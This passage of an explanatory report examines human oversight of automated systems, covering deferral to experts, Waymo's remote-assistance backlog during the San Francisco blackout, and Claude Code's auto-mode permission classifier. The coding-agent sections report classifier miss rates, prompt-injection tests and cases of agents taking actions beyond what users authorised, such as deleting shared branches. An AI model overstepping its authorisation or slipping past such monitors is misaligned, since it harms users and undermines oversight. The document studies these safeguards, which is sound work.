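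Zhang and colleagues report that FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods on four sets of images, at every split of work between machine and expert that they tested. The experts were simulated here too, and their chance of a mistake depends only on how many cases they have handled. A fresh expert therefore does equally well on easy and hard cases, which is generous, because real readers would probably do worse on the cases that the machine finds difficult. The simulation also leaves out the effect of breaks, since the expert never recovers during a session.

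### When each reader has limited time

A tired reader is one reason to limit deferral, and a shortage of readers is another. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, give each person or model a fixed share of the cases. A hospital might assign 90% to a machine and 10% to a radiologist. Wu and colleagues prove that the best policy sends each case to whoever has the highest value of:

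*expected accuracy on this case − price of that reader's time*

They call the second term a shadow price, because nobody pays it. It is whatever number gives each reader the planned share of cases. With one machine and one radiologist, the radiologist gets the cases on which their advantage over the machine is largest. Suppose they can take one of these four:

| Case | Machine | Radiologist | Radiologist's advantage |
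|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| B | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| C | 90% | 97% | 7 points |
| D | 95% | 96% | 1 point |

The radiologist is better than the machine on all four cases, so basic learning to defer would hand them all over. If the radiologist can take only one, the system should hand over case B. The machine is least certain about case A, but the radiologist isn't much better there.

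In practice, the system has to learn both the accuracies and the penalties as cases arrive. It keeps a running count for each reader. For a radiologist who should get a quarter of the cases, the count rises by 0.75 whenever they get one and falls by 0.25 whenever they don't, but never below zero. The penalty is a multiple of this count, which the system subtracts from the radiologist's expected accuracy. After a run of deferrals to one radiologist, the system therefore sends them the next case only if they have a larger advantage in expected accuracy.

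Wu and colleagues tested the method with simulated readers, with recorded answers from human annotators, and with several kinds of AI model. It did better than assigning the same shares at random. The recorded answers make this stronger evidence about people than FALCON's simulations, but because they were fixed in advance, the test couldn't show how the workload the system assigned would affect people's accuracy. The method assumes that the correct answer arrives soon after each decision, which rarely happens in screening.

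The radiologist's share of cases is a target as well as a limit. If the machine were better on every case, the radiologist would still get the quarter where the machine's advantage is smallest. That may be worthwhile to keep radiologists in practice, but it would reduce accuracy somewhat.

### Predicted disagreement and useful answers

Screening services use disagreement between readers to decide which cases need another opinion. A system could try to save more time by asking a person only about cases where it predicts they would disagree with the AI. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should Humans Step In?* that this works badly in the review of scientific papers.

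The researchers used 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and split reviewing into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the strength of the evidence. A language model scores every aspect, and a human reviewer gives an opinion on only a few. A statistical model then combines both to predict the average score, from 1 to 10, that the paper's reviewers gave it. The task is to choose which aspects of each paper to ask the human about, rather than which papers to send to a human.

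Their main rule ranks each aspect by the product of two quantities:

*(effect on the overall score)² × variance in the human opinion that the AI's scores can't explain*

To see how this differs from disagreement, suppose the AI and the person both score each aspect from 0 to 1. On clarity, the AI's score is always exactly 0.3 higher than the person's. On evidence, the AI gives every paper 0.6, while the person gives half of them 0.5 and half 0.7. The average disagreement is 0.3 for clarity and 0.1 for evidence. But the system can work out the person's clarity score by subtracting 0.3 from the AI's, so asking for it would add nothing. Asking about evidence would separate the stronger papers from the weaker ones.

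With GPT-5-mini as the AI, predictions from its scores alone had an average error of about 0.70 points. Adding the human reviewers' opinions on three aspects chosen by the main rule reduced this to 0.475, about the same as the 0.481 from their opinions on all ten. With two aspects, choosing those with the largest predicted disagreement was hardly better than choosing at random. Its average error was 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than the main rule's, depending on the language model and the prediction method.

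Ranking aspects only by their effect on the score also failed, and was often worse than choosing at random. Even an aspect with a large effect may not be worth asking about if the AI already predicts the person's opinion of it well. The main rule selected evidence, originality and significance for every paper, so a fixed list of those three would have done just as well here.

Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract human opinions on each aspect from published reviews, rather than asking anyone new. The same reviews supplied the overall scores they were predicting, which probably made the predictions look better than they would be in practice. When they used one reviewer's opinions to predict the average score of the others, opinions on two aspects still closed 86–94% of the gap between using only the AI's scores and adding all ten human opinions.

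The result suggests caution about sending mammograms to radiologists because a model predicts that they will disagree with the AI. If the AI scores every image from a new machine too high, the predicted disagreement will be large, but adjusting the threshold for that machine would fix the problem without asking a radiologist. The result doesn't count against arbitration in breast screening, because arbitrators step in after two readers have disagreed about a recall, and their answer can change what happens to the woman.

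A rule based on variance can also miss something rare but important. Fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed ethics, so human opinions on it hardly varied and the rule never selected it. Tan and colleagues recommend that the people responsible decide in advance which aspects a person must always check. Including ethics adds one question per paper.

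## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

Requests for help from driverless taxis are much less predictable than the workload of a breast-screening programme, and the cars may be stopped in traffic while they wait for an answer. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco led many Waymo robotaxis to request help at once, and the company couldn't respond fast enough.

When a Waymo car can't confidently choose how to proceed, it sends a query to a remote worker. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the worker can advise the car on the safest action but doesn't take control. The car may reject the advice. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a worker that it can cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating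 the real world*, a blog post about the blackout, the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars.

The public record doesn't show whether disagreement in an ensemble triggered the requests. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) says only that the cars handle "uncertainty" cautiously. The trigger could equally have been a low score from a single model or a fixed rule for certain junctions. Whatever the trigger, the blackout is evidence of what can happen after a system requests help.

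### How the backlog formed

The power failed after a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E. Smart Cities Dive reports that the outage affected about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of the city's total. The times below come from that report, Waymo's filing, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

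| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 1:09 pm | PG&E's "significant outage" begins |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | The outage peaks, and Waymo starts returning some cars to depots because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number |
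| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a blocked fire engine |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives the most reports of problem cars |

Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and had no notable trouble with them in the first few hours. In the evening, the cars' requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply. Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or how long the replies took.

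Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 requests arrive each minute and staff can clear 40. The queue grows by 60 a minute, so after ten minutes 600 requests are waiting. The newest will wait 600/40 = 15 minutes, even though staff are working as fast as before. If arrivals then drop to 20 a minute, the queue shrinks by only 20 a minute and takes another half hour to clear.

In a real fleet, requests would slow down as the queue grew, because a waiting car doesn't ask again. Suppose each of 1,000 cars asks once for every ten minutes it spends moving, and staff can handle 40 requests a minute. The cars send 100 requests a minute at first, but fewer as more of them get stuck. The queue levels off at about 600 cars, when the 400 still moving send 40 requests a minute. A manager might mistake the steady queue for recovery, even though 60% of the fleet is stopped.

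### Why average load is a poor guide

On an ordinary day, the same 1,000 cars might each send a request once every 50 minutes, which is 20 requests a minute. Staff who can clear 40 a minute then have twice the capacity they need on average. If the cars send requests independently, more than 40 will arrive in one minute only about once a month, and staff will usually clear the excess in the next minute. Judging by months of such records, the company would seem to have plenty of staff.

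The blackout makes every car in the area uncertain for the same reason, so their requests for help are no longer independent. Requests jump from 20 to 100 a minute, then fall only because more cars are stuck waiting for a reply. Enough staff to answer all 100 would be idle 80% of the time on a normal day. A query budget based on average load therefore needs a separate plan for events that make many cars request help at once.

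Two months after the blackout, Waymo (2026) disclosed that, as of 17 February 2026, it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one agent for about 43 cars. According to Futurism, roughly half of the agents are in the Philippines.

This ratio doesn't show whether Waymo has enough staff, which also depends on how often cars send requests and how long each one takes to answer. Waymo's director of product management told a city hearing in March that the company analyses demand in detail and can add agents. But it could presumably have added agents in December too, and the backlog still formed.

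### How many cars stalled

According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its robotaxis drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, just under two per car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says in its account of the hearing that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, but that figure is almost certainly a count of stops. Fortune had reported that the company operated only hundreds of robotaxis in the city, and The Voice of San Francisco also distinguished between cars and stops in its report on the hearing.

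Even the count of 1,593 stops is a poor measure of the backlog. The CPUC counts a stop only when a car can't proceed for at least 120 seconds without outside help, so the total leaves out shorter waits. Waymo also says its total may include cars that were just stuck in traffic.

Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA says people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 instances. A Waymo spokesperson gave nearly the same total in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), with 62 retrievals by the company's roadside staff or tow trucks and two by first responders. SFMTA says first responders moved cars in at least four incidents, and that city records probably miss others because crews had more urgent work than recording them. The public sources don't establish which count for first responders is correct.

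At a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo refused to give the number of stops, claiming confidentiality. It released the number three weeks later. SFMTA still lacks data on how long the cars waited and where, which would show whether they blocked routes that buses and ambulances needed.

### Why stopping became unsafe

A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance sent at 5:14 pm to a call near 7th Street, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire off Grant Avenue, although the first crew had already reached the fire within four minutes. SFMTA also lists seven incidents in which Waymo cars blocked public transport, including one that delayed a vehicle by 41 minutes. In total, it found reports of 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

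The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers to the hotline. Meanwhile, the city was receiving about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, though most were unrelated to robotaxis.

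Stopping is a sensible default for one car on a quiet street, where other drivers can go around it and a remote worker soon replies. At a busy junction during a blackout, other drivers have less room to pass, the reply takes longer, and more robotaxis arrive and stop for the same reason. A resident told Fortune that five Waymo cars were crowding the junction outside his apartment.

The stopped cars can also trap each other. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed in images of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he points out that staff may then have to free particular cars first. Even if a worker tells the car at the back to proceed, it can't move while the one in front is still waiting.

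The cost model in the introduction treats d, the cost of the default, as a fixed number. In the blackout, d rose with the number of cars that took the default in the same place. Software that counts only the delay its own car causes will underestimate d, and so will an engineer who tests one car at a time. Stopping can be unsafe even without crowding. The car outside the substation got in the firefighters' way more than two hours before the backlog began.

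### What a better default needs

According to Waymo's filing, the cars "wait until their requests are addressed". Whatever they did while waiting was therefore also their default, with no stated time limit.

The car needs somewhere to pull over. Smith wants the engineering standard that defines levels of automation to set a minimum for what counts as a safe stopping state. Under that standard, a level 4 car has to reach such a state without human help, while a level 3 car can rely on a person to take over. He says a car that just pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3. Pulling over is easier before the car enters a junction than after, and kerb space may run out if hundreds of cars look for it at once.

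A time limit on waiting for a reply would keep a brief stop from becoming a roadblock. In live traffic, the limit should be much shorter than the fifteen minutes in the introduction's example, because each minute of waiting does more harm.

The car's action when time runs out matters just as much. It is still acting cautiously if it turns off and parks, but if it crosses without confirmation, it does what it wouldn't do two minutes earlier, and the only new information is that nobody answered. Where crossing without an answer is acceptable, the car probably didn't need to ask.

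Telling the cars about the wider outage would prevent many of the requests. When a hundred cars are at a hundred dark signals, their requests are partly about whether the power is out in the area, and a person can answer that once for all of them. In the invented example, this shared answer has to prevent more than 60 of the 100 requests a minute, because staff can clear only 40. Cars would still have to send requests about local conditions, such as whether cross traffic is giving way.

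All this assumes that the car can reach someone. Smith points out that if a power cut also took down wireless communications, the cars couldn't receive remote help. Waymo attributes the December delays to the number of requests, but an earthquake could both cause a surge in requests and cut off communications. A car therefore needs a default it can carry out without a connection.

### Koopman's criticism and Waymo's changes

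Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune that Waymo's problems during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. In his view, the company couldn't handle so many cars needing help at once, and should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having problems.

The timeline supports him on the suspension. Waymo waited almost an hour after requests began to surge to suspend service, and the city received the most reports after the suspension. Suspending early makes sense because the streets don't clear immediately, as the cars may have to pass more dark signals to reach a depot or a parking space.

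Waymo told the hearing that it hadn't suspended service immediately because it wanted riders to reach their destinations. But it could have refused new bookings while finishing the trips in progress. PG&E's forecasts of when power would return also proved too optimistic.

Koopman's distinction between management and software is less convincing. The staff shortage became dangerous because the software made the cars wait in the road for a reply. The same shortage would have done much less harm if the cars had been able to park themselves after a short wait.

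Waymo has added an alert that warns its managers when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, which helps reveal that the requests share a cause. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context. Waymo expects those cars to cross dark signals more decisively and send fewer requests. It also told the hearing that it had introduced a kind of triage for operational problems and improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but it didn't say how many people it had added.

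Triage can help a lot with the worst cases. In the invented queue, a car that blocks an ambulance would wait fifteen minutes if it joined at the back. If staff answer it first, every other car waits only 1.5 seconds longer. The benefit depends on a good ranking, as it does in Fleet-DAgger, which ranks robots that need help, and a car may not know that it is blocking an ambulance three streets away. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments recommended feeding their "avoid the area" notices into Waymo's software, but Waymo wouldn't commit to this at the hearing.

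A car may stay stuck even when remote staff reply quickly. Waymo's remote staff don't drive the cars, and a deputy fire chief told the hearing that they sometimes can't get a stalled one out of the way. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that some US staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a lane at 2 mph. When Waymo described this feature to Congress in February, it had never used it outside training.

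More decisive crossing brings back some of the risk that the confirmation checks were meant to reduce. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, so a car that applied the four-way-stop rule there could have driven against an officer's signal. According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 for a software update because of problems at manually controlled junctions and in closed freeway lanes. The article doesn't link the recall to the blackout update, but it does show that knowing about an outage isn't enough to cross every dark junction safely.

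### Regulators and later failures

SFMTA asked the CPUC to work with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles on requiring emergency plans from robotaxi companies. The plans would become more demanding as a fleet grows, and companies would have to test them with city agencies. Koopman similarly said in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, a Reuters analysis reposted by iTiger, that regulators would be "derelict" if they didn't require a company that had mishandled a blackout to prove it could handle an earthquake.

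A 2024 California law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds. That limit is much shorter than 53 minutes, but it applies to the hotline and not to the cars' own requests, so a company could meet it and still leave hundreds of cars waiting at junctions.

U.S. Senator Ed Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026 to ask how often their vehicles need human help, where the remote staff work and how long the connection takes. His office later called on the federal road safety regulator to investigate, and said he was working on legislation to restrict the use of remote operators.

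A similar stall occurred in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes some stopping in the middle lanes of ring roads instead of pulling over. Police reported no injuries. Caixin Global (2026) reported that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops, so this fleet may have stalled without a backlog of requests. China then suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

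*Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that in July, Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours. A car that stays stopped long enough can therefore become unable to do anything else.

The closest parallel came on 18 November 2026, when heavy rain flooded some of San Francisco's streets. Waymo cars blocked several junctions, apparently because they wouldn't drive through the water, and the company paused its service at around 11 am. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) notes that Waymo had made the opposite mistake earlier in the year. In May, it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. A car that enters floodwater too readily endangers its passengers, but if every car in a flooded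 city stops at the water, stopped cars can fill the streets again.

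## Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent can wait for an answer much more safely than a robotaxi in traffic can, because a command that hasn't run can't do harm. Coding agents use a language model to edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, and many ask for permission before each step that could cause damage. Almost all of the requests are for harmless steps, though, and a developer who sees a hundred a day may stop reading them.

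According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the coding agent used to ask by default before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). Users who found this tiresome could tell it not to ask again about certain commands, or switch the prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. In practice, many users would therefore have had no check on the agent's actions without an automated one.

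Anthropic introduced such a check, called auto mode, in March 2026. From 14 August it was the default for new sessions on three of the company's plans. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode.

### Refusing first and asking later

Auto mode lets routine actions such as reading a file go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes what happens to riskier ones:

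1. A classifier, which is a language model with instructions about what to block, receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because these might persuade it to approve something dangerous.
2. In the first stage, the classifier gives a one-word verdict and errs on the side of blocking.
3. If it flags the action, the second stage runs. The same model looks at the same material again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.
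4. If the decision is to block, the system refuses the action, tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer way.
5. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and calls the user. If the agent is running without a user, the program ends.

The classifier runs one model in up to two stages, so it isn't an ensemble. Only the last line of the model's instructions changes between stages. The model refuses an action if it judges that the action is dangerous and that the user hasn't authorised it. The second stage checks only actions that the first stage flagged, and it can clear them.

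Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old parallel versions of the code). The agent looked for matching branches on the shared server and tried to delete them. Auto mode would block this, because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

KnowNo's robots and Waymo's cars ask a person first and wait, whereas auto mode takes its cautious default first and asks a person only when the default keeps failing. Under the cost model from the introduction, auto mode's order makes sense if taking the default loses little and people often answer wrongly. The default usually loses little here, since the agent typically needs just one more attempt after a refusal.

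### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. The company suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex, but the approval rate is weak evidence for this. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, an attentive user who cared only about danger would approve 99.9% of the prompts. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a different design.

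Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

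The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in this table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the system had asked the testers to decide on the 937 blocked commands, and they had answered as they did in the study, they would have stopped only 137. This is the strongest argument for refusing first. The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a backup, since they caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (about 5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. Commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too.

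The testers might have been more careful if they had seen only a few prompts. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change. Each tester saw one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the timing was random. Fatigue can't fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about 83% of them even early on.

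The study has other limits. Anthropic commissioned it and used it to justify a change to its own product. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command couldn't damage anything they cared about. Developers may read commands more carefully when their own projects are at risk. The comparison also covered only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

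Developers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were, though many admit to lapses. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. Of these 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a faster tool.

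Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes don't necessarily review its actions closely before approving them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading passwords, and found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

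### How many flags are worth attention

The precision of a flag is the share of flagged cases that needed attention. We can estimate it roughly from the error rates Anthropic has published for each stage of the classifier. On 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and both stages together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the first stage alone missed 6.6%, and both stages together missed 17%.

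Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are then dangerous and 99,900 are harmless:

| | Dangerous actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Precision | Dangerous actions not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% | 0 |
| First stage only | 93 | 8,492 | 1.1% | 7 |
| Both stages | 83 | 400 | 17% | 17 |

The second stage removes about 8,100 false alarms but lets through ten additional dangerous actions, so it avoids roughly 780 false alarms for each additional dangerous action it misses. If a false alarm wastes one minute, that saves 13 hours of work per missed action. The trade is good if the missed action deletes a scratch file, but not if it destroys a customer database.

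The result depends heavily on the assumed share of dangerous actions, which Anthropic doesn't give. The precision of both stages together falls to 2% if one action in 10,000 is dangerous and rises to 68% if one in 100 is. The 17% miss rate is also uncertain because it is based on only nine misses in 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. That would hardly change the precision, but the number of missed dangerous actions in the last row could be anywhere from 9 to 30.

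Even at 17%, five of every six flags are false alarms. If each flag went to a person, that person would soon have good reason to expect the next one to be false. Auto mode instead sends flags to the agent, which isn't subject to alert fatigue.

### Evidence from real sessions and outside tests

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged how harmful the agent's actions were and whether the user had asked for them. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

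This comparison covers real work, but users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, so users who followed this advice would have put their riskiest work in the manual group. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more minor problems in auto mode, its share of serious ones would look smaller for that reason alone.

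Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of the 720 attempts against each of three recent Claude models in auto mode succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against the company's latest models with the permission checks switched off, so the test couldn't show much about how much protection auto mode adds.

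An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found much higher error rates on harder tasks. It tested auto mode on 128 requests written to be vague about which files or systems the agent could change, or how risky the change was. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Among the actions the classifier evaluated, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

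The classifier blocked about 30% of the unauthorised actions and 32% of the authorised ones, so on these tasks a refusal gave almost no indication of whether the action was allowed. Ji and colleagues point out that their requests are very different from ordinary traffic, so their figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They also tested the early 2026 version, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the project. Still, the results suggest that auto mode is much better at recognising an obviously destructive command than at working out what a vague request permits.

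The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment still got through. He wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Long before coding agents, hospital researchers studied what happens when people receive too many warnings. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five San Francisco intensive care units, with 77 beds in total, for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, including silent text messages. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

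Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against the recorded signals and found that 88.8% were false. The precision was therefore about 11%, below the 17% estimated for auto mode. Even among the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

Other hospitals have reported similar or higher numbers. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites an average of 350 alerts per bed per day at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, and 771 in one of its intensive care units. It also cites an older one-week count in a children's unit, where 68% of 2,176 alarms were false and staff had set off another 26% while handling the patient or equipment. Only 5.5% of the alarms led to a change in treatment.

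The harm to patients is well documented. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing the alarms, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* cites US Food and Drug Administration figures of 237 deaths from neglected alarms between 2002 and 2004, and 73 alarm-related deaths in a four-month survey in 2010.

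Fitting alarm limits to the patient can reduce the number of alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of such efforts, includes a study in which staff adjusted the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by 15%. Alarms that needed no action fell by 43%, and patient safety was not compromised. In *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, nurses with a reminder tool adjusted alarm limits more often than a control group, and they responded faster than before.

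But changing the alarm settings may not be enough. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) found that new default settings combined with standard training didn't do enough about alarm fatigue in an intensive care unit. Nurses who have learned that most alarms are false may need a long time to stop expecting false alarms.

Drew and colleagues recommend changing the monitors themselves. A monitor could wait briefly before reporting a spike, and it could sound an alarm for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can last for days, only when the episode starts or ends. Like auto mode's second stage, the delay removes many false alarms but may miss or delay a few real ones. A coding agent's safety check can block a command without calling anyone, whereas a monitor can't treat the patient, so every remaining alarm still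 has to reach a nurse.

### Do fewer prompts make people more careful?

If false alarms wear people out, a system that prompts them only about doubtful actions should get better answers. In a related study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as sorting email and arranging a trip. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, for example by offering to buy travel insurance or read private messages.

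One group of people approved or denied all 18 actions. For another group, a model allowed eight actions automatically and passed ten to the person, including all seven that went beyond the request. Those seven made up 39% of the prompts in the first group and 70% in the second, but people in the second group weren't more likely to block them. They blocked 53.9%, compared with 59.6% in the first group, a difference that could be chance in a study of this size.

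Yan also let a third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, with a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but this group blocked fewer unrequested actions than either of the others.

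The study is a preprint by one author and used imaginary money and messages. Eighteen actions are too few to tire anyone out, so it can't show whether fewer prompts would help after a long day. Its definition of an error is debatable, because someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may want it. It does show that people often approve an extra action even when it appears in plain language and they have few others to consider.

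### When refusing first blocks wanted work

Refusing a single action can stop the agent from finishing the whole job. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shall We Approve?* on 682 tasks in which the agent could easily cause harm while doing what the user had asked. Without any approval step, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm and the agent completed 57.4% safely. With auto mode, those figures fell to 14.8% and 44.0%.

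Wu and colleagues used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, and the runs without approval used different software around the agent, so refusals may not explain the whole difference. Every task also contained a hazard, which is far from typical of daily work. The researchers were also proposing their own check, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and undoes it if its effects look harmful. When this check replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier, harmful outcomes fell from 14.8% to 10.0% and safe completions rose slightly to 45.5%, so better protection doesn't have to block more wanted work.

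At Gusto, a company whose engineers use auto mode, about 10% of sessions had at least one refusal. Anthropic calls this evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal.

A wrong refusal is harder to notice than a wrong prompt. The user sees a prompt and can correct the agent, but after a refusal the agent may switch to a slower method or leave out part of the task. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would be extremely rare in ordinary work, so the rule that calls a person after three refusals rarely alerts anyone to an isolated mistake. The rule is more likely to help when the user wants the blocked action, because the agent will probably keep getting the same refusal.

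The user could also settle some refusals in a few words. Someone who asked for a clean-up of old branches knows whether that included the ones on the server. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier. The user knows best what they agreed to, as with KnowNo's question about which bowl to heat. A system could therefore refuse plainly destructive actions by itself and ask when the only doubt is what the user meant, provided such questions stay rare enough for people to read them.

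Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. They also want users to be able to indicate whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. This distinction matters even more when the agent continues after a refusal, because it determines whether the agent should look for another way to get the same result or give up on it.

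### Human review for high-stakes changes

When Anthropic described the design of auto mode, it warned that the mode is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August, when it announced the new default, it repeated that users should review changes to important production systems themselves. In the survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

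The advice works only if reviewers are careful, and high stakes don't guarantee that. The same survey included 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could injure people or disrupt operations. For six of the seven types of action, they reported approving actions without close review more often than the other developers did. Among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, by contrast, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. Both surveys rely on self-reports.

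Reviewers may do better when they have something concrete to examine. Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what the agent has changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. A plan may help similarly, because the user makes one decision about the whole job before the agent starts.

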